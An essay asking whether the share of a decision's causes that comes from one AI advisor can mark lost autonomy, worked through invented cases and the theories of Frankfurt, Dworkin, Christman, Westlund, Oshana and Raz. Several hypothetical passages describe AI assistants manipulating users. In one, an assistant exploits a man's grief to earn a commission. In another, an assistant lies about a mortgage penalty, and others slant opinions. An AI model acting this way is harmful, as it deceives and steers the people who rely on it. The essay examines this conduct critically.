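# Measuring how far a single AI advisor dominates the causes of a person's decision

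## What it means to say one AI advisor dominates a decision

Personal autonomy is, roughly, a person's capacity to act on beliefs, values and reasons that are in some important sense her own. Almost nobody makes an important decision alone, and people do not normally lose their autonomy by asking a friend or a doctor for advice. But a single conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, can now supply the facts, do the arithmetic, draw up the options and recommend one of them in one sitting. The person who then acts may find it hard to tell how much of the decision was hers.

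One proposal is to work out what caused a person's decision and what fraction of that causal contribution came from the AI. If most of it came from one AI, that is a sign, under this proposal, that the person's autonomy has eroded, even if the AI never lied to her or pressured her.

The question has become practical because many people now take personal decisions to a chatbot. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026*, for the Pew Research Center, that about half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026 and about a quarter used them daily. Most of that use has nothing to do with life decisions. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and found that people asked what they themselves should do in about 6 per cent of them.

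The proposal is also attractive in theory because it does not require a decision to have a right answer. Researchers mostly study reliance on AI with coding tasks or factual questions, where they can count how often people accept the system's wrong answers. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs as Oracles* that this method fails for personal questions put to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Nobody can mark "Is this relationship right for me?" as correct or incorrect, and the logs often don't make clear whether the user took the advice. A causal measure would avoid the first problem but not the second.

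Asking people how much they rely on an AI is a poor way to measure its influence on their decisions. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) describes a poll in which 39 per cent of US users said they were growing overly dependent on LLMs for answers. That figure may be too low or too high, because people seem to be bad judges of their own AI use. When 52 people donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues, only 12 correctly named the role in which they used AI most. Having the AI make or approve a decision ranked first in the logs but third in the participants' own accounts. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) separately measures what people think of an AI, whether they notice its influence and how far their decisions change, because these can vary independently.

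### Lena's mortgage

Lena has £40,000 in savings and must decide how much of it to put toward her mortgage. At first she leans toward £10,000. Her brother suggests £12,000, and an AI assistant suggests £30,000. She pays £26,000.

The case is invented, but people often combine sources this way. Kemp reports in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* that, among US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year, 73 per cent had done their own internet research, 35 per cent had asked family, 32 per cent had gone to a professional adviser and 18 per cent had used an AI tool. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many people used several sources.

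Anything that made a difference to the £26,000 is a *causal input*. The two recommendations are causal inputs, and so are the interest rate on the mortgage, the return on her savings, her dislike of debt and her wish to keep something back for a new boiler. A *source* is the person, system or document an input came from. Lena is a source herself. The AI may be the source of several inputs, if it also told her how much interest she would save. Tracing inputs to sources means deciding where to stop, since Lena may have got her dislike of debt from her parents. Stopping at whoever gave her the input is sensible for most purposes, but it would count one source as two if her brother got his £12,000 by asking the same assistant.

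The AI's *causal share* is the fraction of what produced the decision that a stated method of division assigns to it. The method has to be stated because different methods give different fractions. Suppose that Lena, who paid £26,000, would have settled on £11,000 if she had consulted only her brother. The AI then accounts for £15,000, which is 58 per cent of what she paid and 94 per cent of the £16,000 by which she departed from her first inclination. Psychologists who study advice would compute the weight of advice, which divides how far she moved from her first inclination by how far the AI's figure was from it, and get 80 per cent. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things, and "the AI's share of Lena's decision" could mean any of them.

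The £11,000 was also an assumption. It depends on the *baseline*, which is whatever we assume would have replaced the AI's advice, and other baselines are possible. If Lena would have spent the evening searching the web and ended up at £18,000, the AI's contribution shrinks to £8,000, or 31 per cent of the payment. If she would have gone to a human financial adviser who also said £30,000, and would have listened just as closely, the AI made no difference to the sum, even though the £30,000 reached her from the AI.

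The right baseline depends on the worry. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical treatment of an AI that can act only by talking, uses as its baseline a person whose choices do not depend on what the advice says, and measures the advisor's power by how far it can move her from that baseline. This suits the question of how far an AI could steer Lena. For the question of whether chatbots have made her decisions less her own than they would have been five years ago, the better comparison is probably between the AI and the web search. Real data seldom show what a person would have used instead of the AI. In Anthropic's sample, 22 per cent of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, but the company says transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead.

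In a *counterfactual test*, we ask whether the decision would have been different if the advice had been removed or changed. Removing the advice and changing it can give different results. If the assistant had said £15,000, Lena might have paid £14,000, which would show that she was responding to the figure. If she would have paid £26,000 whatever figure it gave, the conversation might still have mattered, perhaps by making her feel confident enough to spend the money.

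In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) uses this test to define influence. An AI system influences someone when it convinces them to take an action they would not otherwise have taken, and the definition also covers beliefs and feelings. By this definition, the AI influenced Lena.

The AI can have made a difference to her decision without dominating it. Her brother passes the same test if she would have paid £27,000 without him. Her £40,000 in savings passes more clearly than either, since without savings she would have paid nothing. Because several causes can pass this test, it doesn't show which was the largest. Showing that one cause made most of the difference requires a further rule for dividing the credit. The best-known such rule is the Shapley value, which averages what each cause adds over every possible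 order of introducing the causes.

Lena also decides only once, so nobody can observe what she would have decided if she had not opened the app that evening. Researchers get round this by randomly assigning people to talk to one system or another and comparing the groups. Gausen regards such trials as the best available method, because influence depends on the user, the setting and the length of exposure. But the trials give averages. If the average effect across a thousand mortgage holders is £15,000, the AI could have shifted Lena's decision by £30,000 or not at all.

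### Four routes into a decision

So far the AI has influenced Lena's decision by *recommending an answer*. This is the easiest kind of influence to see, and how often assistants recommend an answer can depend on settings the user has forgotten. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested several models on 20 choice scenarios and counted the answers that told the user which option to take without laying out the trade-off. When the assistant's memory held neutral material, at most 3 per cent of answers did this. When the researchers planted a preference there, the rate rose to 95 per cent for DeepSeek, 80 per cent for Gemini and 38 per cent for GLM, but hardly changed for two other models, Luna and Haiku. A stored preference for short answers, which many users might set for convenience, produced rates between 3 and 38 per cent.

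An AI can also *supply facts*. If the assistant tells Lena, wrongly, that her lender charges nothing for early repayment, she may reach £26,000 by her own reasoning without ever hearing a recommendation. This route is at least as common as the first. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), commissioned a survey of 5,026 consumers in April 2026. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* found that 16 per cent of those who manage any of their own finances used AI to help. Of that group, 72 per cent had it summarise or explain information and 61 per cent had it suggest what to do. Many evidently did both, so a single conversation will often involve both routes.

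An advisor can also dominate a decision less visibly, by *choosing which options the person considers*. If Lena asks an assistant how much to overpay on her mortgage, it may offer £20,000, £25,000 or £30,000. She picks freely among them, but does not think about putting the money into her pension because the assistant didn't suggest it. Predictions can have a similar effect. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports that people tied their expectations of what they would do to an AI system's predictions, and came to regard fewer futures as plausible. This happened without any rule or social pressure to make the prediction come true, and the system did not need any real ability to predict.

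An AI can influence a decision by choosing which options a person sees, which makes it harder to sort good uses of AI from bad ones by the form of the request. Cheng and colleagues distinguish asking an AI to be a "decision-maker" ("What should my fitness goals be?") from asking it to be a "strategist", which maps out possible approaches and leaves the choice to the user. The distinction is sensible, but a strategist that lists only three of ten possible options has already made much of the decision, and a measure based only on who made the final choice won't capture that influence.

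Lastly, an AI can *shape what the person values*. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes conversations, some with 200 or more exchanges, in which the AI acted as a moral arbiter of users' spending, dating and careers. It told them what they "should" and "must" do, and users often adopted its moral language as their own standard. More subtly, slanted writing assistants change the opinions people hold afterwards as well as the text they produce, according to research reviewed in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026).

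If the AI has already influenced Lena's values, all the calculations above are wrong, because they treat her first inclination, £10,000, as her own contribution. Suppose she had spent the previous winter talking to the same assistant about money, and that without those conversations she would have leaned toward £4,000. Then £6,000 of her starting point came from the AI, and a method that starts measuring on the evening of the decision wrongly credits that amount to Lena. This is hard to fix. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* leaves changes in what the person wants to future work, and the easiest experiments to run, in which someone gives an estimate, sees advice and revises, cannot detect such changes.

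In all four routes, Lena makes the payment herself. An *advisor*, human or AI, gives a recommendation the person is free to reject, so software that moves the money on its own is not an advisor. Such software may soon be common. The FCA says a fifth of UK consumers would be likely to use AI that acts autonomously in their finances within pre-set goals. In those cases, what a person has delegated matters more than the share of causes behind her decision.

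### Marker or definition

The proposal is good only if someone can compute the share, the share tracks autonomy, and someone can set a threshold. Lena's case suggests that one can compute several shares, and that the hard part is justifying one method and one baseline over the others. Even a perfectly measured share might rise and fall for reasons unconnected with whether Lena's decisions are her own. Even a natural-sounding threshold such as "more than half" gives different results depending on the baseline. Measured against the whole payment, Lena's share is 58 per cent if the baseline is her brother's advice and 31 per cent if it is a web search. A threshold that suited mortgages would also look absurd for antibiotics, where most patients rightly take nearly the whole decision from a doctor.

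How well the advisor's share has to work depends on whether we use it as a marker or a definition. A *marker* is evidence that something may be wrong, while a *definition* states what the wrong is. For example, a bank treats the use of the same card in Leeds and Lisbon within an hour as a marker of fraud, but the fraud itself is someone spending the customer's money without her permission. The marker gives a false alarm when the customer has lent the card to her husband, and it misses a thief who shops near her house. The bank still uses it because it catches enough thieves to justify the false alarms.

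If the proposal is a definition, losing autonomy means having too much of one's decision come from one AI. A single clear counterexample would refute this. Lena could take the assistant's figure of £30,000, check its calculations against her mortgage statement, find that the interest saved exceeds what her savings earn, and hold back £4,000 for the boiler. The AI's share of her decision would be as high as before, but it is difficult to see what autonomy she would have lost.

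The proposal survives that case if a high share is read only as a marker that a decision was not the person's own. But someone then has to establish by other means which decisions were not the person's own, and show that high shares are more common among them than elsewhere. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) suggests what those other means would involve. It locates the concern in the authorship of a decision and looks at how the user arrived at it: whether she had real alternatives, acted on reasons of her own, and could have disagreed. Her say-so is not enough, since a coerced person may state her decision firmly and someone who has gradually outsourced her judgement may be happy with the arrangement. Answering these questions requires knowledge of how the decision came about, but does not require calculating the advisor's share.

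A marker set to catch large shares can also miss cases that matter. Suppose the assistant recommends no sum but tells Lena, falsely, that her lender will fine her for paying off more than £10,000. She would have paid £11,000 after talking to her brother, and now she pays £10,000. The AI has changed her payment by £1,000 out of a possible £40,000. The marker would miss this, and if lost autonomy were defined as a large share, her decision would count as fully her own even though she based it on a falsehood.

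## Whether autonomy depends on where a decision came from

When the assistant falsely tells Lena that her lender will fine her, most people would say the decision becomes less her own, even though the lie changes her payment by only £1,000. Explaining why requires an account of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) groups the conditions philosophers propose for autonomy into two families. Competency conditions concern abilities such as rational thought and self-control, while authenticity conditions concern whether the desires and values a person acts on are her own.

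Most of the disagreement is about authenticity. On some accounts, a desire is a person's own if she endorses it now, wherever it came from. On others, it matters how she acquired it or what power other people have over her. A causal share describes where a decision came from, so it bears directly on autonomy only if autonomy depends on a decision's origin.

### Four people who decide to become nurses

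Four invented people each give up a job to train as a nurse.

Nadia talks the idea over for a month with an AI assistant, which recommends nursing. She asks for its reasons, checks the salary against the official pay scales, thinks about whether she is content to let its recommendation settle the matter, and enrols.

Colin is torn between nursing and accountancy. The company behind his assistant earns commission from a nursing college, and the assistant brings up his late mother, who was a nurse, just before asking what he has decided. He chooses nursing and doesn't notice the connection. He would have stayed in accountancy without that remark.

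Ruth, who has never used a chatbot, grew up in a religious community whose elders ran the school, chose the books and taught that nursing the sick is the best way to spend a life.

Ibrahim reads brochures from ten colleges and weighs them with care. Each college has independently and knowingly overstated what new nurses earn, and those figures persuade him.

Suppose we divide up the causes of each decision by how strongly they pushed toward nursing. The largest outside source gets 80 per cent of Nadia's decision, 90 per cent of Ruth's, 10 per cent of Ibrahim's and 2 per cent of Colin's. These figures are stipulated, and Colin's depends most on how the causes are scored. By a counterfactual test, the remark about his mother made all the difference, because he was so evenly balanced that a tiny push was enough.

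### Endorsing one's own motives

Philosophers of autonomy developed hierarchical accounts from *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971), which was about free will. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. He thinks having such volitions is essential to being a person.

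Frankfurt's main examples are drug addicts with the same irresistible physiological craving. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants his desire to abstain to win. When he takes the drug, he acts against his will, even if no one else had any part in it. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it faded. His will is not free, since the craving would move him whether he liked it or not, but Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely and "of his own free will". His addiction and his wish to be moved by it both cause his action, and either would be enough on its own.

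In a footnote, Frankfurt supposes that another person deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. He thinks the addict and that person could both be fully responsible for the drug-taking. He compares them to two people who, unaware of each other, flick two switches at the same moment, when either switch would turn on the light. Each is fully responsible for the light, though neither is solely responsible. So even if the AI accounts for 80 per cent of Nadia's decision, she may bear more than 20 per cent of the responsibility for it, because responsibility need not add up to 100 per cent.

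On Frankfurt's account, all four trainee nurses count as autonomous, provided each wants to be moved by the desire to nurse. He places no restriction on the basis on which people form second-order volitions, and he sees no incoherence in someone else being responsible for a person's having free will. If he is right, the share would be evidence about autonomy only where an outside influence makes people act on desires they would rather not act on.

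Many philosophers think Frankfurt's conditions are too lenient, because a person brainwashed into endorsing a terrible act could satisfy them. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life From Legacy*, describes this as a popular objection to any "structuralist" account, meaning one that looks only at how a person's attitudes fit together when she acts. In the cases discussed in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (2011), the manipulator covertly instils a whole set of desires and values through conditioning or social engineering, without using force. The victim then chooses to do what the manipulator wants.

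Doubting whether a desire is authentic can also start a regress, because we can then doubt the second-order attitude that endorses it, the third-order attitude that endorses that one, and so on. Frankfurt replies that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no further question arises for her. This stops the regress, but it doesn't establish that the desire is authentic, because a skilled brainwasher would produce the same decisiveness.

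Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, also requires people to identify with the influences that motivate them, but he adds that the process of identification must meet procedural constraints, a condition usually called procedural independence. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes him as saying that nothing may influence the process in ways that make it "in some way alien to the individual". Manipulation and deception are the obvious examples of such influences.

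In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin allows that someone can autonomously join a monastery or an army and afterwards do largely as she is told. He does not require *substantive* independence, in which the content of a person's desires is independent of other people. So Nadia meets his condition. Colin does not, because the assistant exploited his grief to earn a commission, and Ibrahim does not, because ten colleges deceived him. Whether Ruth meets it depends on how the elders taught her. She can if they argued with her and let her argue back, but probably not if they punished doubt.

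The weak point is the word "alien", because much depends on which influences it covers. Vice argues that a person can satisfy both of Dworkin's conditions and still lack autonomy. For measurement, though, the condition is already more demanding than a causal share, because applying it requires knowing how an influence worked, and two influences of the same size can work very differently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the 1988 book treats autonomy as a feature of a person's life more than of her separate acts. On that view, an assistant's high share in the causes of one career choice would have little bearing on whether she is autonomous. If the same assistant accounted for most of her choices over ten years, that would at least be relevant evidence.

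### How a motive arose

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, defined autonomy partly by the process through which a person acquires her beliefs and desires. He added this element to the theories of Frankfurt and Dworkin, as Quante (2012) explains in *Autonomous by default*. Mele (1993) quotes Christman's conditions in full in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she attended to its development and did not resist, or would not have resisted had she attended. Her lack of resistance must also not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

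The verdict on Colin's autonomy depends on how he would have reacted if someone had shown him the commission agreement and pointed out the timing of the remark about his mother. If he would have resisted the pull toward nursing, he was not autonomous with respect to it. But he might have said that he was glad of the reminder, and that she was a good reason to become a nurse whatever the company's motive, in which case he could count as autonomous. No record of the conversation shows which reaction he would have had.

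Ibrahim would almost certainly have resisted had he known that all ten colleges were inflating the pay, so he fails the test. Nadia followed the process as it happened, so she has nothing to discover about it. Ruth's case depends mainly on the condition about inhibited reflection. If her schooling left her unable to think critically about it, her approval of it now does not count.

Mele noticed that Christman's conditions require a person to be rational only when reflecting on how the desire developed, so she could meet that requirement and still be irrational today. Christman told him in correspondence that he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present. Even a historical account of autonomy therefore needs a check on the person's current abilities, which a complete causal record would not provide.

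The case usually cited in favour of historical accounts is also Mele's, from his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she values philosophy above almost everything. Beth is equally gifted but prefers a more varied life. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly instil Ann's values in Beth. When Beth reflects on her new values, she wholeheartedly endorses them. The two women now have much the same psychology, yet most people judge that only Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own. If they are right, autonomy depends partly on how a person acquired her values.

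But autonomy may depend on how a source influences a person, not on its share of the causes. Suppose we add that Ann owes her devotion almost entirely to one teacher, whom she met at sixteen and argued with for years. The teacher then accounts for as much of Ann's motivation as the brainwashers do of Beth's, yet Ann still seems autonomous. On Mele's diagnosis, Beth's history undermines her autonomy because the brainwashing bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life. Ann's teacher could influence her only through that capacity.

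### Answering to others, and living under their control

Relational accounts give other people a larger role, and Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, distinguishes two kinds. On causally relational accounts, relationships help people to develop and exercise autonomy. On constitutively relational accounts, a person's social position is part of what her autonomy consists in. The constitutive kind creates a problem for the proposal that the causal kind does not. If the elders could forbid Ruth to take a job but have never needed to, that power may have caused nothing in her decision. A division of causes would then give it no share, even though it is part of her social position.

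In *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009), Andrea Westlund ties autonomy to a person's disposition to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. The person must treat the challenge as calling for an answer, but she doesn't have to convince anyone. In a symposium on relational autonomy by Benson, Christman and colleagues (2011), Christman suggested treating this disposition as a competence, on the grounds that someone who lacks it cannot properly sift her reasons. Other people would then matter only so far as a person needs them to develop it. Westlund thought that answerability involves more than sifting reasons well.

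On either reading, the test concerns what someone would do if challenged. Nadia passes because she can explain why nursing suits her. If her only reason were that the assistant had recommended it, the verdict would be less clear and would depend on whether she had good grounds for deferring. Colin can defend nursing too, since he had decent reasons on both sides before anyone nudged him. Ibrahim can produce a careful argument, although one of its premises is false. Ruth passes if she can engage with someone who thinks her community is wrong, but not if she can only repeat what the elders taught her.

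Marina Oshana is among the writers who set a stricter standard, requiring substantive as well as procedural independence. A person must also be free of external constraint, especially from other people, when she forms her desires and plans. On this view, a woman who freely agrees to live under someone else's orders loses autonomy, however well she reflected beforehand. Critics reply that this builds a particular idea of the good life into the concept of autonomy and makes it hard to describe, for example, a devout nun as autonomous. Defenders think an account that calls a willing servant self-governing leaves out what people value about autonomy.

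On Oshana's account, advice that Nadia can ignore is not a constraint, but an employer's requirement to follow the assistant would be. Colin and Ibrahim are not autonomous because they lack procedural independence, which Oshana also requires. Ruth's case depends on whether the elders can still overrule her. That is a question about [domination], and the size of their past influence does not settle it.

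### Where share and autonomy come apart

Applied to the four trainee nurses, the accounts give these verdicts.

| | Nadia (one advisor, after reflection) | Colin (covert nudge) | Ruth (one doctrine) | Ibrahim (ten misleading sources) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share from one source | 80% | 2% | 90% | 10% |
| Frankfurt | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Dworkin | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Depends on whether she could question the teaching | Not autonomous |
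| Christman | Autonomous | Not autonomous, if he would have resisted | Depends on whether her schooling inhibits reflection | Not autonomous |
| Westlund | Autonomous | Autonomous | Depends on whether she can answer critics | Autonomous |
| Oshana | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Depends on whether the elders can overrule her | Not autonomous |

A rule that flagged any decision where the advisor's share was above half would flag Nadia's and Ruth's but not Colin's or Ibrahim's. Yet Nadia is autonomous on all five accounts, while Colin and Ibrahim are not autonomous on three of them. On four accounts, changing a fact about Ruth's schooling or community would change the verdict on her autonomy, even though the advisor's share would still be 90 per cent.

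Defenders of the proposal could object that the ten colleges among Ibrahim's sources should be grouped together as parties with something to sell, which would make their combined share large. This grouping is sensible, but it requires us to know that the colleges had a common interest in misleading him, and if we knew that, we would hardly need to measure their share.

Kant's view of autonomy gives an older reason to doubt that a low outside share protects it. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, recall that for Kant, people fail to govern themselves when they blindly obey authority, but also when they act on whims without asking whether they ought to. Someone who quits her job on an impulse, without consulting anyone, has no advisor among the causes of her decision but still fails to govern herself in Kant's sense.

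These cases rule out defining lost autonomy by the share. The share could still serve as a marker of lost autonomy, but that depends on whether people who take most of a decision from an AI are usually more like Nadia or more like Ruth, and we cannot learn that from invented cases.

### Two accounts written with AI in mind

Philosophers writing about AI have mostly adapted these older theories. Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. A person has authenticity when her beliefs, values and motives are not the product of manipulative or distorting outside influences. She has agency when she can act on them, which requires meaningful options. Prunkl lists manipulation, deception and the shaping of preferences to fit the available options as risks to authenticity. The risks to agency include paternalism, losing opportunities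 or freedoms, and losing the ability to make decisions after handing too many of them over.

A causal share could pick up some of this. A manipulative assistant that strongly influenced people would have a large share, but so would an honest assistant with good arguments. Lost opportunities are harder to detect. Prunkl gives the example of a racially biased algorithm that keeps people from getting health care. Someone who doesn't know that the algorithm has ruled out a treatment may choose among the remaining ones without any advice. Lost competence may be easier to detect, because the assistant's share of similar decisions might rise over the years, though it might also rise because the assistant had improved.

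Prunkl argues that to find out whether a system manipulates its users, researchers have to test whether users endorse their decisions after critical reflection, not only observe what they do. This follows Christman's later view that a decision is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after such reflection. Researchers could therefore supplement the share by telling people how an influence worked and then asking whether they stand by their decisions. For instance, they could explain that a stored preference for short answers had made the assistant more likely to recommend one option outright. The assistant under study should not give this explanation, since it could influence the reflection as well.

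In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) consider autonomy in one area of skill at a time, so a doctor might lose autonomy in diagnosis but keep it in the rest of her life. Within each area, they look at skilled competence (the ability to make informed judgements) and authentic value-formation (the ability to form values and preferences that are genuinely one's own).

Competence can suffer immediately because AI systems rarely show when they are failing. A radiologist running an MRI scan can see that a patient has stopped holding his breath and knows the image will be inaccurate. Someone reading an AI's output usually gets no such warning, so she can't tell when to rely on it and when to check it. Comparing the AI's share of the causes across decisions might reveal this problem, though its share for a single decision would not. If an AI influences people as much when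 it is wrong as when it is right, they are evidently not telling the two apart.

Competence can also decline over time. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers, and about how to do tasks unaided, as they relied more on AI. In another study, students gave better feedback on each other's work with AI prompts and did significantly worse once the prompts stopped. This is weaker evidence of decline, since the students may have failed to improve rather than lost skill. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be deskilling in the strict sense. To detect a real decline, researchers would have to test people without the AI before and after a long period of use. They could use the share to decide when to run such a test, but not as a substitute for it.

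Not every decline in skill is a problem. A programmer who can no longer write much code alone may still produce better software with an assistant, and Buijsman and colleagues think that may be a good trade. They worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values.

They propose as a minimum condition that a person must in principle be able to notice that her values have shifted, because otherwise she can't judge whether the change fits who she is. They cite Jakesch and colleagues' study of slanted writing assistants, in which only 10 per cent of participants noticed the slant when it agreed with their existing opinion, and 30 per cent when it did not. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, people classified medical images with help from a biased AI, then classified more without it. They still made more errors in the second stage than people who had never had its help.

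A share measured at the moment of decision would miss this influence, just as it would miss Lena's earlier conversations about money. The AI's share would be zero for the second set of images, even though its bias was still affecting the answers.

The share also can't distinguish a doctor who is persuaded from one who is afraid. NarxCare is an American system that predicts whether patients requesting opioids may be addicted. Buijsman and colleagues describe how doctors who prescribe more than it advises are labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licences. NarxCare might have the same share in the decision of a doctor who follows it out of fear as in the decision of one who finds its predictions convincing. But it is no longer really an advisor to the frightened doctor, since rejecting its recommendation could end her career.

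### Why a single source might still matter

The best case for the proposal starts from the historical accounts. If Beth's history can deprive her of autonomy even when her present state of mind looks healthy, then we have to look at where motives came from, and a causal share is at least an attempt to do that. Relying on a dominant source also makes a person more likely to miss mistakes. Suppose each independent source has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a given mistake. Someone with one source will miss it 70 per cent of the time, while someone with five will miss it about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵).

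The arithmetic only works if the sources are independent and reasonably honest, which is why Ibrahim's ten sources didn't help him. It also counts every source that could have exposed a mistake, whereas a share measures only what actually moved the decision. When Nadia checked the salary against the official pay scales, they confirmed what the assistant had told her, so the check may have had almost no influence on her decision to go into nursing. If they had shown a much lower figure, she would have stayed where she was. She could therefore be well protected against error even though the assistant's share was 80 per cent.

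The argument is stronger when one source supplies someone's standards as well as her options. To apply Christman's test, Ruth has to ask whether she would have resisted her upbringing, and she needs some standard to judge it by. If all her standards came from the elders, she may well approve, but her approval is little evidence of autonomy. The same could happen to someone who asks one assistant what to do, then what she should care about when choosing, and finally whether its advice was any good. Buijsman and colleagues similarly consider gradual changes in values harder to detect and repair than lost skills, partly because it becomes unclear which values were authentic to begin with. So a single source's high share in shaping a person's values would be more worrying than a high share in one decision, but much harder to measure.

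The standard reply is that every value has outside causes. Christman himself starts by observing that nobody is self-made. People even reflect on their values in a language they learned from others. If outside causes were enough to defeat autonomy, no one would be autonomous. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any plausible account of basic autonomy must imply that most adults have it.

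This reply refutes the idea that autonomous people must be the origin of their own values. It is a weaker answer to the worry about concentration, because a person's values can have many outside causes or few. Ruth and a woman who grew up with two quarrelling grandparents both got their values from other people, but the second woman always knew that someone she loved disagreed.

Getting most of the influence on a decision from one source can't by itself make the decision non-autonomous. Many children get their first language and most of their early morals from one household, and grow up to be autonomous adults because they later meet people who think differently and can take their views seriously. An assistant that accounts for 80 per cent of the influence on a decision but points out who would disagree and why leaves a person that opportunity, whereas one that accounts for 20 per cent and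 gently discourages her from asking anyone else may not.

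## Choosing to defer to an advisor, and being in an advisor's power

Maya is flying to Malawi and takes medicine for an irregular heartbeat. Her pharmacy sells three kinds of malaria tablet, and she doesn't know which is safe with her medicine. The pharmacist tells her to take the second kind, so she does. If he had named the first or the third, she would have taken that. She knows she is letting him decide, and she is glad to.

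The advisor's share of Maya's choice is close to 100 per cent, and an AI that checks drug interactions could have the same share. If a high share shows that someone's autonomy has eroded, Maya's should be badly eroded. She *deferred* to her advisor, meaning that she adopted his conclusion because he gave it, without weighing the reasons herself. Philosophers were arguing about whether autonomous people can defer long before chatbots existed, mostly about deference to governments and scientists.

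### Making advice one's own

*In Defense of Anarchism* (Wolff, 1970) argues that no state has a right to its citizens' obedience. The argument rests on a demanding view of autonomy, in which autonomous people take responsibility for their actions, and this involves working out for themselves what they ought to do. They may take advice, but they have to judge whether it is good. Wolff contrasts a mathematician, who accepts a colleague's proof because he can see that it is valid, even if he would never have thought of it, with someone listening to an explorer, who has to take the explorer's word for what is over the mountains. Wolff says that responsible people learn about their moral obligations only in the mathematician's way.

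Maya took the pharmacist's word, as one would take an explorer's word. Wolff would say she forfeited her autonomy on this one question, since he says the same of himself when he puts himself in his doctor's hands. He doesn't think this is foolish, and even wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, "it is ever reasonable not to do so". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes Wolff as believing in an inviolable duty always to act on one's own moral assessment. His case against the state requires a duty that strong, but his remarks about the doctor are much less strict.

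Maya's near-total deference goes with a loss of autonomy, though a harmless one, so Wolff seems to support using the share as a marker, but two of his own examples count against it. The mathematician got the entire proof from someone else and is still autonomous. Wolff also imagines himself on a sinking ship where everyone is obeying the captain. He follows the captain's orders because disobeying would add to the confusion, and he would follow a passenger's orders if people had started obeying a passenger instead. The orders determine where he goes and what he does, but he doesn't count this as obedience because he has decided for himself that following them is best. On Wolff's view, then, autonomy depends on whether the person exercised her judgement, and she can do that while taking all her instructions from someone else.

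### Letting someone else's judgement replace one's own

Maya did exercise some judgement, since she decided that the pharmacist would choose better than she could. This kind of consideration is central to Joseph Raz's *service conception* of authority, his reply to Wolff. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conception has three parts. Under the *normal justification thesis*, one person normally has authority over another if the second is likely to act better on the reasons that apply to her by following the first person's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Under the *dependence thesis*, the directives should rest on reasons the second person already has. Under the *pre-emption thesis*, the directives replace those reasons rather than adding to them.

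Maya already has reasons to avoid malaria and to avoid upsetting her heart. The pharmacist considers both and names a tablet. Suppose she has a hunch that the third kind would be gentler. According to Raz, she shouldn't weigh her hunch against his answer, because he has already considered which kind would be gentler.

Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose that, on questions with two possible answers, the pharmacist is right 95 per cent of the time and Maya 60 per cent, and that their mistakes are unconnected. They will disagree on 41 per cent of questions, and he will be right in about 93 per cent of those disagreements. If she always follows him, she will be right 95 per cent of the time. If she follows her own answer in half of their disagreements, picked at random, she will be right only 77.5 per cent of the time. If she could weigh his answer against hers perfectly, she would do no worse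 than by deferring, but only because she would never give her own answer enough weight to override his.

Maya can still govern herself when the pharmacist's share of the causes is nearly 100 per cent, because she decided whom to rely on as well as which tablet to take. The pharmacist accounted for almost all of the second decision but may have had nothing to do with the first. A measure that starts when she asks her question will miss the first decision, in which she exercised her judgement.

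The argument holds only if she made that first decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two readings of Raz's reply to Wolff. On the first, a person autonomously chooses to suspend her judgement on certain questions because she has good grounds to think she will do better that way. On the second, following the authority need only lead her reliably to act on good reasons, even if she has never thought about the arrangement. Only the first reading makes deference a form of self-government. The second gives up the idea that she has a duty to be autonomous. Someone who drifted into asking an AI everything might meet the second standard but not the first.

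Pre-emption also has limits. A manager's instructions may replace an employee's own views about efficiency, but not her reasons to avoid something dangerous or immoral. Raz allows people to override a directive when it is clearly mistaken, provided they don't reopen the question every time. If the pharmacist had told Maya to swallow forty tablets at once, she would have refused. Her readiness to refuse matters a great deal to whether she is still in charge, but it doesn't affect the pharmacist's share as long as he gives sensible advice.

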